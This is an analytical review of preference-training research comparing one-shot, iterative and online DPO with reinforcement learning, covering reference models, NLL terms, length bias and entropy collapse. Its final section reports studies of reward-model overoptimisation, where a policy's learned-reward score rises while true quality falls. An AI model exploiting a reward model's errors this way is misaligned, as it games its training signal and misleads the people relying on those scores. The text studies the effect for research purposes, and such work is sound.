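On GSM8K, the final model scored 81.6% and one-shot DPO scored 61.8%, but only 8.5 points of that difference came from the three later rounds. The other 11.3 came from adding an NLL term in the first round, which used the same pairs as one-shot DPO. On ARC-Challenge, the NLL term added 2.0 points and the later rounds added 1.9. On MATH, they added 5.3 and 3.1 points respectively.

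The gains on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 in the next three. Pang and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts limits progress. A model that solves more of its training problems also produces fewer wrong answers to learn from. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. On GSM8K, the researchers sampled at a higher temperature from the third round onwards to make the responses more varied, hoping to get enough wrong answers. The rounds therefore differed in the number of pairs or the sampling temperature, as well as in the policy that generated the responses.

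Pang and colleagues tested whether extra data would work as well as a second round by running one round on GSM8K with twice as many pairs. The resulting model reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. At face value, additional pairs account for 1.7 of the 4.9 points gained in the second round, and updating the model accounts for the other 3.2.

The control probably gave the single round less new information than a second round would have. The researchers doubled the pairs by taking more per problem, apparently from the same 30 solutions, whereas a second round adds 30 newly checked solutions. Training time may also have differed. Their usual limit of 5,000 steps, with 16 pairs per step, covers 80,000 pairs, but the doubled dataset contained about 110,000 to 120,000. If that limit applied, the single round could not have used all its data, while two rounds could run for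 up to 10,000 steps. The 3.2-point advantage is also only about twice its sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

Pang and colleagues selected checkpoints more carefully. They chose the number of training steps using 1,000 problems held out from the training set, rather than GSM8K's test set, then trained again with those problems included.

### Multi-round DPO against reinforcement learning

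In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared repeated DPO with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They ran six rounds of DPO on 8,000 problems from MATH, pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones. The two reinforcement learning models in the table, SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, started from the same model and trained on the same prompts. DPO-R1-Zero is another group's iterative DPO model, trained on 200,000 questions.

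| Accuracy (%) | Math500 | Minerva-Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | AIME24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 32.0 |
| Six rounds of DPO | 74.8 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 67.5 | 26.7 | 48.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 77.2 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.8 |
| PURE-VR | 79.8 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 47.7 |
| DPO-R1-Zero | 76.8 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 62.5 | 26.7 | 47.0 |

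Tu and colleagues conclude that multi-round DPO matches reinforcement learning, but the average scores depend heavily on two very small tests. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so one answer changes a model's average by 0.67 points, which is more than the gap between six rounds of DPO and SimpleRL-Zero. On the three larger tests, DPO averages 49.0%, SimpleRL-Zero 49.4% and PURE-VR 52.8%. These results support the conclusion well for SimpleRL-Zero but make it doubtful for PURE-VR. SimpleRL-Zero's scores come from its developers' report, so the evaluation conditions may not match.

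The saving in computation is clearer. Tu and colleagues needed four A800 GPUs for about a day, or one for about three days, which is 72 to 96 GPU-hours. PURE-VR took 192 GPU-hours on the similar A100, and SimpleRL-Zero took about 1,150 on the faster H100. Tu and colleagues expect DPO to compare less favourably over long training, where they think it lacks exploration and the potential for sustained improvement.

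Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of online DPO with GRPO has better controls, since both methods had the same starting model, prompts and source of rewards. Online DPO was slightly ahead on Math500 and NuminaMath and clearly ahead on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored five points higher with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but GRPO scored four points higher with GPT-4o as the judge. The computation per step was not equal, because GRPO trained on every response it sampled for a prompt and online DPO trained on only two.

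### When the labeller changes as well

Tu and colleagues' experiments on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B show more clearly what repetition adds. The base model averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests. A single round of DPO raised this to between 62.2% and 64.0%, depending on how the researchers selected the pairs. In a separate three-round run, the average rose to 62.7%, then 64.0%, then 65.8%. One round with careful selection therefore matched two rounds of the ordinary method, and the third round added 1.8 points.

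In that run, Tu and colleagues also updated the labeller, a process reward model that scores each step of a solution. Before each new round, they trained it on fresh judgements from the much larger DeepSeek-V3, using about 7,500 queries each time. The later gains may come partly from this extra supervision. On a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the best single round added only 1.1 points to an average of 25.4%, so the gains depend heavily on the starting model.

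Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, changed the labeller more drastically. They first checked a model's solutions against answers from GPT-4o, and later against the most common answer among the model's own samples. They found that this order worked better than the reverse. With Mathstral-7B, accuracy on MATH rose from 58.3% to 68.6%. They also used different sets of prompts, so the ten-point gain does not isolate the effect of repeating rounds with the same labeller and prompts.

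### Looking for the cause of the gap

Online training has an advantage if its labeller uses information that the offline pairs do not contain. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) removed this advantage by training the online labeller on the same pairs as the offline policy. Swamy and colleagues later used the same control. Tang and colleagues trained T5 models with the IPO loss on four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The online and offline runs differed only in where the responses came from.

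They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the base model, and judged them with a separate preference model that was not used in training. As the divergence grew, both online and offline policies improved and then got worse. At a given divergence the online policy was generally better, and its best score was higher on all four datasets, by a wide margin for summarisation and helpfulness. A stronger update alone therefore cannot explain this gap, although it might explain the one in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs. The online runs all used one group of settings, while the offline results pooled a search over many, so tuning favoured the offline policies. Computation was not equal, because online training also had to generate responses and fit a labeller.

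Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

- The online data cover a wider range of responses.
- The offline responses are of poor quality.
- The offline policy is worse at telling good responses from bad ones.
- Losses that contrast two responses work badly offline.
- The models are too small.

The gap persisted with larger models and with a loss that does not contrast pairs, and neither data coverage nor response quality explained it convincingly. Using responses close to those of the starting policy did reliably improve offline training, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' result.

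This finding does not contradict Kim and colleagues' theory of coverage. Tang and colleagues tested whether online data help because they are more diverse, and a diverse dataset can still have poor coverage in Kim and colleagues' sense if most of its responses are unlike anything the target policy favours.

More surprisingly, Tang and colleagues found that offline policies were better than online ones at identifying the preferred response in a fixed pair, but generated worse responses. Across the experiments, classification accuracy had little relation to the quality of the responses a policy generated. A developer who chose an offline checkpoint by its accuracy on held-out pairs could therefore pick one that generates poor responses.

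*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes a different cause, that the penalty for leaving the reference model works badly on offline data. Under this hypothesis, offline training gives too much weight to responses the reference model would rarely write, and the distortion grows as the policy moves away from that model. This would explain why offline policies over-optimise more easily.

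An experiment on a much narrower task fits that account. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that offline DPO with a small β could stop producing output in the required format, while online GRPO kept to it. The offline loss compares only the two responses in each pair, so it does not directly control the probability of other responses. The online model generated malformed responses during training and received a penalty of −1 for each. However, the two methods differ in both the loss and the source of the data, and the explicit format penalty alone may explain the result.

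### When one-shot DPO can keep up

Later work generally confirms the advantage of online data but finds that more of it is not always better. In *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), online and hybrid methods outperformed purely offline ones on three chat benchmarks. The best method, a hybrid, kept useful examples from an existing dataset and generated new responses only where they were predicted to help. It beat online DPO while generating and labelling 42% fewer responses and taking 53% less time.

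The best source of data also depends on the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) found that on-policy responses worked better for some models and off-policy responses for others. To explain this, it proposes that models pass through stages of preference training that require different combinations of diversity and quality. This makes sense for a weak starting model, because a comparison between two of its own poor responses contains no example of a good one.

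The quality of the offline dataset also affects how large the online advantage appears. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran one-shot DPO on five public datasets with the same training settings. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.1% over 14 benchmarks before DPO. It averaged 50.2% after training on the worst dataset, which contained only code, and 54.0% after training on the best. On MATH, the five results ranged from 14.9% to 22.7%. The datasets differ in size, which explains part of the spread. But Djuhera and colleagues also filtered and combined the five into a new dataset 30% smaller than the best one, and training on it gave higher scores on important benchmarks.

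One problem Djuhera and colleagues found was unreliable labels. In four of the five datasets, an independent reward model agreed with the marked preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Replacing such a dataset with fresh, consistently labelled responses could improve a model even if their freshness made no difference. The study trained no online model, so although its results show that a poor dataset can widen the gap, they do not show whether a well-chosen one would close it.

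One-shot DPO has the strongest case where new responses are expensive to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses it to train agents for long research tasks because online reinforcement learning is costly for them. The fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and each of the two best attempts is paired with each of the two worst. After filtering, this gives about 21,000 pairs for a single round of training. The model still benefits from training on its own responses, but the method does not collect new ones after the model is updated.

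## Experiments comparing losses and reference models across rounds

Two responses written by the current policy are often very similar, so they give the labeller and the loss less information than pairs from an external dataset do. Shen and colleagues measured this with Mistral-7B-Instruct by comparing its own responses with those in UltraFeedback.

| Source of responses | Text similarity | Log probability, chosen | Log probability, rejected | Difference |
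|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.64 | −361.5 | −461.1 | 99.6 |
| The model itself | 0.86 | −107.8 | −110.4 | 2.6 |

They suspect that this similarity harms iterative DPO because forcing the model to separate two similar and highly probable responses can produce too large a gradient, which leads to long, uninformative answers. None of their experiments varies similarity alone.

The DPO formula partly supports this. At the start of a round, the policy equals the reference model and every pair has a gradient weight of β/2, so a pair with nearly equal reward scores counts as much as one with a clear winner. But the loss raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other, so much of the gradient cancels where the two share text. Pairs of similar responses may therefore produce only small updates in a poorly chosen direction.

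### Scaling the reference term

Let s_θ be the log of the chosen response's probability divided by the rejected one's under the policy, and let s_ref be the same quantity under the reference model. The DPO loss for a pair is then −log σ(β[s_θ − s_ref]). Shen and colleagues multiply the reference term by slightly more than one:

−log σ( β[s_θ − (1 + α)·s_ref] )

They call this α-DPO and try values of α from 0.02 to 0.05. (This α has nothing to do with the mixing share in the derivations of the target policy.) The gradient weight becomes

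β · σ( β[(1 + α)·s_ref − s_θ] )

Suppose β = 0.1, α = 0.05, and the reference model gives two responses log probabilities of −100 and −130. Then s_ref is 30 if the labeller chooses the more probable response and −30 otherwise. The table shows the gradient weight, divided by β, at the start of the round and after training has raised s_θ by 20.

| Loss | At the start | After a change of 20 |
|---|---|---|
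| DPO, either label | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| α-DPO, more probable response chosen | 0.537 | 0.136 |
| α-DPO, less probable response chosen | 0.463 | 0.104 |

α-DPO thus gives more weight to pairs on which the reference model and the reward model agree. That makes sense if most disagreements are labelling mistakes, which is plausible when the responses are nearly identical. But a disagreement can also mean that the reference model is wrong, and those are the pairs from which the policy has most to learn. For a pair with the average difference of 2.6, the starting weight is 0.503, so the change matters only for pairs with much larger differences.

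The new term also changes the target policy. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is smallest when s_θ equals (1 + α)·s_ref plus the score difference divided by β. The target is therefore

π ∝ π_ref^(1+α) · exp(r/β)

Raising the reference model to a power above one makes its probable responses even more probable. Shorter responses are usually more probable, because each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number below one. For example, two responses might have equal scores and the average log probability of −0.27 per token, but lengths of 300 and 400 tokens. One round solved exactly at α = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the shorter response over the longer by 3.9, and five such rounds with a moving reference would multiply them by about 1,700. Actual rounds stop well short of the exact solution but still favour shorter responses, so α-DPO works partly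 as a length penalty.

Shen and colleagues notice the resemblance. In their data, length correlated with log probability at −0.69, while s_ref correlated with the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses at only −0.47. They reasonably conclude that their loss does more than regulate length, but the weaker correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from its other effects.

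Their full method, AIPO, adds an NLL term with weight λ, which is minus the chosen response's log probability divided by its length.

### AIPO against other losses

Shen and colleagues compared the losses on Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in rounds of 20,000 pairs. One of the losses was SimPO, which uses no reference model. It compares the two responses' average log probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed margin.

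SimPO's scores rose quickly over the rounds, but its responses became much longer than those from any other method. α-DPO reached competitive scores with much shorter responses, and its advantage was clearer in comparisons at equal length. Adding the NLL term to α-DPO, which gives AIPO, noticeably improved scores at a given length, while adding it to ordinary DPO made little difference.

Because the model and labeller were the same throughout, these results show that the loss affects how fast responses get longer, but not that overestimated gradients are the reason. α-DPO's target favours shorter responses, which would produce a similar pattern even if similar pairs caused no trouble. The search over settings also favoured AIPO, which was tried with six combinations, while DPO was tried with three values of β.

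The growth in SimPO's response length is surprising, since its loss divides each response's log-probability by its length to avoid favouring long responses. This division probably doesn't address the cause of the growth. It keeps length out of the comparison of probabilities, but the reward model's scores still determine which response training makes more likely, and SimPO has no reference model to keep the policy near its earlier lengths.

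Shen and colleagues also compared AIPO with SPPO, the self-play method that trains against the previous policy.

| Base model | Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SPPO | 28.5 | 31.0 | 2,163 | 21.8 |
| | AIPO | 29.6 | 37.8 | 2,423 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SPPO | 38.8 | 39.9 | 2,066 | 34.0 |
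| | AIPO | 46.2 | 45.3 | 1,977 | 33.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | SPPO | 53.3 | 47.7 | 1,803 | 51.1 |
| | AIPO | 57.1 | 54.1 | 1,986 | 56.7 |

AIPO has the higher length-controlled win rate on all three models. The result is clearest on Llama 3, where its responses are also slightly shorter. On the other two models, its responses are 10% to 12% longer. The Arena-Hard column is less reliable because Shen and colleagues picked each AIPO checkpoint by its Arena-Hard score. AIPO also has the model write new prompts in every round, so the table compares two full training procedures and can't show which loss is better.

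The base model also matters. Shen and colleagues found that stronger models generally had less trouble with length under ordinary iterative DPO, while two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct had severe trouble.

### Length penalties

A more direct remedy is to penalise length in the loss. R-DPO, proposed by Park and colleagues in 2024, trains towards the score minus a fixed penalty per token. Its exact target is π_ref · exp((r − a·L)/β), where L is the response's length and a is the penalty per token. With a moving reference, each round applies both the score and the penalty again, so the balance between them stays constant. If the reward model overvalues each token by more than a, responses still grow, but more slowly. If a is too large, they shrink in every round.

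As alternatives to a length penalty in the loss, Lanchantin and colleagues list using a reward model less biased towards length and selecting checkpoints by length-normalised reward. They used the second because it is simple. Selecting checkpoints does not change the training, so it can only pick the checkpoint least affected by length bias. Shen and colleagues mention limiting length when the model generates candidates, or considering it when choosing the pair, but tested neither.

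A fixed length penalty assumes that extra length is undesirable, which is not true of every task. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on mathematics, a program checked the answers, so there was no reward model to favour length. Responses still became gradually longer in the stable runs, while in the unstable runs they became far too short. Whether responses grow or shrink therefore depends on which ones the labeller marks as chosen, and a penalty tuned for chat could do harm on mathematics.

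### When the chosen response loses probability

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen response's probability during training. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' log ratios. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.3 each, and all other responses share the remaining 0.4. After training, the chosen response has 0.2, the rejected one 0.02 and the others 0.78. With β = 1, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.10, even though the chosen response has lost a third of its probability. The 0.38 that the pair lost has gone to responses that nobody compared.

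Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* why the chosen responses lose log probability. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the responses that the reference model writes must lose log probability on average. This follows from the definition of KL divergence when the average is taken over the reference model's responses. Rafailov and others proposed in an earlier paper that the chosen responses must be among those that lose log probability, because developers have usually fine-tuned the reference model on them.

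Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the conclusion does not follow. A policy could produce the same average by raising the probability of the chosen responses a little and lowering that of the rejected ones a lot, but in practice both usually fall.

Their own hypothesis is that if both probabilities happen to fall early in training, the loss soon becomes too flat to reverse the decline. As training separates a pair, the gradient weight shrinks and the loss surface flattens. But a small gradient weight also slows whatever is pushing the probabilities down, so the hypothesis better explains why the chosen response's probability might not recover than why it keeps falling.

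Displacement should matter less when the policy generates new pairs often. If probability moves to bad responses that were not in any pair, the policy starts to generate them, and the labeller can reject them in the next round. One-shot DPO has no next round, so these responses never receive a label.

### The disagreement over the NLL term

Developers can counter displacement with an NLL term. Pang and colleagues consider it crucial to their reasoning experiments, but Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit when they added it with the same weight of 1 to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics.

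Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the probability of the chosen responses did not fall much in their runs, so the NLL term had little to correct. This account fits Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, in which the log probability of the chosen solutions fell during training without the NLL term and rose with it. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, however, the log probability stayed roughly level under ordinary DPO and the NLL term still helped, so preventing a fall in probability cannot be its only benefit.

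Pang and colleagues' baselines point to another one. They also trained the same base model on the chosen solutions alone, without any rejected ones.

| Accuracy after one round (%) | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised training on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
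| DPO with NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The gain from DPO with the NLL term is close to the sum of the gains from DPO alone and supervised training alone: 17.5 points against a sum of 15.8 on GSM8K, 7.0 against 7.0 on ARC-Challenge, and 5.2 against 4.2 on MATH. Much of the term's value may therefore come from ordinary supervised learning on correct solutions. But supervised training followed by DPO did worse on GSM8K and MATH than supervised training alone. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions also lost probability most clearly when DPO followed supervised training.

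Supervised training on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, because correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem look alike. The DPO term counteracts this by keeping the probability of incorrect solutions down, while the NLL term keeps the correct ones likely.

Under both explanations, the NLL term should help less in online training. Early in a round, the average DPO update already points in nearly the same direction as supervised training on the chosen responses, so the NLL term adds little. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps on pairs from a single model, while Lanchantin and colleagues updated the model that generated their pairs after at most 100 steps in the mathematics runs. Pang and colleagues also included a human-written solution among the correct ones for each GSM8K problem, so some of their chosen responses were not the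 model's own.

Shen and colleagues' results fall between the two. Their rounds lasted 78 steps, and the NLL term barely improved ordinary DPO but helped α-DPO, under which the log probability of both responses fell. Scores had improved despite that drop, so a falling probability is not always a sign of failure.

The term's effect on response length is also worth monitoring. Dividing by length gives each token in a 50-token response eight times the weight of a token in a 400-token response, which Lanchantin and colleagues observed can favour short responses. This may help with a chat model whose answers keep growing, and it could account for some of AIPO's advantage at equal length. In mathematics training where answers are already becoming very short, it could make the problem worse.

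### Moving the reference while the data stay fixed

Gorbatovski and colleagues instead proposed responding to displacement by updating the reference model during training. They published Trust-Region DPO in April 2024, when most iterative methods replaced the reference model only at the end of a round, if at all. In the hard version, the current policy replaces the reference model every τ steps. In the soft version, every training step moves the reference model's weights part of the way towards the policy's. Each update brings the gradient weights back towards β/2 and restores the curvature of the loss.

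The method generates no new responses during training, so any improvement over ordinary DPO must come from the reference model.

The first test of Trust-Region DPO was a toy problem, run with 100 random seeds. Ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the dataset, while both versions of Trust-Region DPO made those sequences less likely and the chosen ones more likely. On Pythia 2.8B, the soft version did best when each step moved the reference model 50% to 60% of the way to the policy, and the hard version gave significant improvements on both dialogue and summarisation with τ = 512. On Pythia 6.9B, the win rate for summaries improved by 8.4% over DPO. On chat benchmarks with Llama 3 8B, the gain over DPO was up to 9.5 points. Versions built on IPO gained more, with 14.3% on summaries and up to 15.1 points on the chat benchmarks.

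A moving reference allows a larger total update, so these gains could reflect a weaker penalty. To check this, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared models at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. GPT-4 rated the Trust-Region models higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, though the ratings covered only 150 provocative prompts and one small model. The compounding formula predicts no difference between exact policies at equal divergence, so any difference has to come from the path that training takes to the target.

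The best soft setting also almost removes the weighting that distinguishes DPO from its naive version. It moves the reference model 60% of the way to the policy at every step, so the reference lags by less than one step on average. The two models therefore hardly differ, and every pair keeps a gradient weight near β/2 however well the policy already orders it. Rafailov and colleagues said the naive version could make a model degenerate, but the models in these runs improved.

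The method has since become a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives instructions for using it in TRL, an open-source training library, with the mixing applied at intervals instead of at every step. The guide overstates the problem with a fixed reference when it says that the KL penalty eventually dominates the loss and prevents improvement. Under a fixed reference, the gradient shrinks when the policy has fitted the labels, which is what the loss is designed to do.

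A second experiment on fixed data gives less reason to update the reference model. Li and colleagues, who trained LLaVA models to describe images accurately, independently varied whether they sorted the pairs from easy to hard and whether they updated the reference model between stages. The table shows the percentage of responses that mention objects absent from the image, and the hallucination rate on a separate set of questions.

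| Data | Reference | Responses with absent objects (%) | Hallucination rate on questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | Moving | 7.0 | 32.3 |
| Sorted | Fixed | 9.7 | 37.5 |
| Unsorted | Moving | 9.0 | 39.6 |
| Unsorted | Fixed | 9.0 | 41.7 |

Updating the reference model helped on the first measure only when the data were sorted. This supports the narrower claim that updating helps when each stage uses a different kind of pair. The tests are small, with 300 images in the first and 96 questions in the second, so the update's two largest effects amount to about eight responses and five answers.

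### Why a fixed reference led to very short answers

In Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO runs on mathematics, a fixed reference model made response length more likely to collapse, and validation reward fell along with length. The derivations, by contrast, suggest that a fixed reference is the cautious choice.

They trace the collapse to the distribution of response lengths, which had one peak at very short responses and another at very long ones. Early in training, the shorter responses were more often correct, so the policy could learn to favour short answers to the point of leaving out the working. This explains why length collapsed, but the same data would also push a policy with a moving reference towards short answers.

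Part of the conflict disappears because a program checked the answers in these runs, so compounding mostly produces more correct answers. A fixed reference also protects less than usual, because a correct answer always beats a wrong one and such noise-free labels give training no finite target.

This explains why moving the reference did no harm. The loss also suggests why fixing it did harm over the course of training, though Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this explanation. On the policy's own responses, the average log ratio to the reference model is the KL divergence, which is positive, and a long response accumulates more of it than a short one. If training has raised the log ratio by 0.02 per token, a 100-token response has a log ratio of 2 and a 600-token response has 12. At β = 0.1, the long response's implicit reward is higher by 1, regardless of which one is correct.

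The implicit reward then ranks the pair wrongly if the short response is correct, which gives the pair a weight of 0.73β. If the long response is correct, the weight is only 0.27β, so updates that favour short responses count nearly three times as much. If the reference model is updated along with the generator, both log ratios start at zero and both kinds of pair have the same weight. The bias weakens as the policy shifts towards short responses, because their log ratios rise, so it can explain the start of a drift more easily than a complete collapse.

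If this explanation is right, a fixed reference should be much safer at a smaller β. At β = 0.01, the two weights would be 0.525β and 0.475β. Lanchantin and colleagues used that value with a fixed reference for instruction following, where responses grew longer, and in an online run that mixed mathematics with chat prompts. The mixed run reached 57.3% on Math500, close to the 58.7% of the run trained only on mathematics with β = 0.1 and a moving reference. So a fixed reference can work on mathematics, but this result doesn't show that the smaller β made it safe, because the chat prompts may have counteracted any drift towards short answers. A run on mathematics alone with a fixed reference and β = 0.01 would be a better test.

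Faster training also made collapse more likely. Raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that damps updates when gradients are tiny, made it less likely. Both observations suggest that the collapse came from unstable optimisation rather than a bad target.

*BPO* (2024) also favoured frequent updates of the reference model, on tasks without checkable answers. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policy-gradient runs were stable when the limit on each update was relative to the policy that had generated the samples, and collapsed when it was relative to a recomputed version of that policy. The comparison with DPO is only an analogy, because that limit blocks individual updates, whereas DPO's reference model defines the implicit reward.

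### Errors that the reference carries forward

*TPMM-DPO* tests whether a moving reference passes on the mistakes of earlier rounds by swapping the labels on a random share of pairs. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on 12,000 prompts from a dataset of helpful dialogue, and a reward model labelled the pairs. Ordinary iterative DPO used the previous round's policy as its reference, while their method used a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far, including the starting model. They learned the averaging coefficients from preference pairs, with an entropy term to keep the average from settling on a single model.

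GPT-4.1-nano judged each model's responses against those of the starting model. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Share of labels swapped | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, both methods | 58.2 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 49.2 |
| Round 2, previous policy as reference | 62.0 | 61.5 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| Round 3, previous policy as reference | 63.9 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
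| Round 2, merged reference | 66.1 | 62.9 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Round 3, merged reference | 70.8 | 68.4 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round. With 10% of the labels swapped, it improved in the second round and declined by 1.8 points in the third. *TPMM-DPO* attributes the decline to errors that accumulate through the reference model. The decline is not much larger than the sampling error on 1,000 test prompts, which is about 1.5 points for each score. But the win rate on prompts from a different dataset fell further, from 57.4% to 51.1%, as did the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano, from 28.7% to 23.4%.

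The results with more noise are weaker evidence. When half the labels are swapped, they contain no information about which response is better, and all the scores stay near 50%. When 70% are swapped, most labels favour the worse response, so the fall to 42.8% shows iterative DPO learning a reversed preference over three rounds. This is compounding as the formula describes it, not a build-up of random errors.

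The merged reference also helped when no label noise was added. Its advantage in the third round was 6.9 points with clean labels, 8.7 with 10% swapped and 5.7 with 30% swapped. The advantage did not grow steadily with the noise, as it should have if the main benefit were to stop label errors from accumulating. A reference that includes the starting model also limits how far changes to the policy can compound across rounds, much like the geometric mix of π₀ and the current policy, although averaging weights only approximates a mix of probabilities. That would help with clean labels too, since the reward model also makes mistakes.

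With 10% of the labels swapped, the third-round win rate was 63.7% with a simple average and 68.4% with learned averaging weights. rDPO, which keeps the ordinary reference term and corrects the loss for a known rate of swapped labels, reached 65.9%. When labels are noisy, changing the loss may therefore help about as much as changing the reference model.

*TPMM-DPO* includes no run with a fixed reference model, so it cannot show that moving the reference caused the decline. The training pairs also came from the latest policy in each round, and a policy that has learned from wrong labels generates worse candidates whatever the reference model is. A run with the same noise that kept π₀ as the reference throughout would separate the effect of moving the reference from the effect of worse candidates.

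## What happens over many rounds and when the model labels its own data

A slight loss of variety or a few labelling errors may do little harm in one round but a lot over many. The online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues are one example of a long loop, because with an interval of one step, each training step is a very short round. Their chat run lasted 1,500 steps.

### Entropy collapse on mathematics

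Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens in the responses sampled for training. On mathematics, this entropy fell substantially under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, while the average response length stayed stable. The fall therefore also occurs without the DPO loss, and shorter answers do not explain it. Offline DPO showed no fall, but the measurement could have missed one because the sampled responses did not come from the model being trained.

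The collapse theorem for consistently ranked preferences does not fully explain this result. In mathematics, many correct solutions tie for the top score, and exact updates would keep their relative probabilities. If the base model solves a problem half the time, restricting it to its correct solutions gives a KL divergence from the base model of only log 2, or about 0.69, over a whole response.

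Another possible explanation is that the labels don't reward variety among correct solutions. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution, so no pair compares two correct ones. A policy that always writes the same correct solution can therefore fit the labels as well as one that writes a hundred different correct solutions. If training happens to favour one solution, the labels don't push the policy back towards the others.

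Entropy fell less on open-ended requests than on mathematics, even when both tasks used a fixed reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that graded rewards, gradual improvement or the use of a reward model may explain the difference. The penalty weight does not explain it, because the penalty was weaker for chat (β = 0.01) than for mathematics (β = 0.1), and a weaker penalty should let entropy fall further. But the optimiser settings also differed, with gradient clipping ten times tighter for chat, so the task may not be the only cause.

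The researchers tried to keep entropy stable on mathematics by adding an entropy bonus to semi-online DPO. They tested four weights between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and stability was difficult to maintain with all of them. Adding an NLL term did not help, and neither did pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, with or without an added GRPO loss. These last two changes use more of the sampled responses, but neither favours a varied set of correct solutions over a single one.

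Low entropy did not prevent high accuracy in these runs, but it may still limit later training. The method skips any problem whose sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, which happens more often when the policy generates similar solutions.

### Overoptimisation when the reward model is retrained

Developers can measure entropy during training, but errors in a reward model are harder to detect. *Overoptimisation* occurs when a policy's score under a learned reward model keeps rising while its true quality stops improving and then falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a way to study this without collecting human labels. A large "gold" reward model labels, in place of people, the pairs used to train a smaller reward model. The gold model can then score the policy's responses at any point in training.

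Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used this arrangement for four rounds. In each round the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers trained a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters on the labels, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO on a policy with 410 million parameters. They varied three choices:

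| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest pairs, a sample from all rounds, or all pairs pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward model | Latest model, average or minimum of all models' scores, or averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | Base model, interpolated weights, or latest policy | The base model was most robust |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the base model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence under all three data options, as long as each round restarted from the base model. This held even when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs, the same number as in the first round, so more data cannot explain that improvement. The new pairs came from an optimised policy, so the reward model was trained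 on the kind of response that optimisation produces.

Pooling did better still, but it gave the fourth reward model four times as many pairs. A sample of constant size from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone, so the advantage of pooling probably comes mostly from the amount of data. Combining reward models helped more at 160 million parameters, where averaging their scores or taking the minimum did almost as well as pooling by the fourth round.

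The run that continued from the latest policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A run that used the same data method but restarted from the base model improved in every round. Interpolating between a round's starting and final weights gave steady average gains, but the worst runs still did not recover. In the interpolation runs, the reference for the KL penalty also changed to each round's new starting policy, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the moving reference.

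For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting every round from the same base model, with the same number of training steps, may contribute to the plateau.

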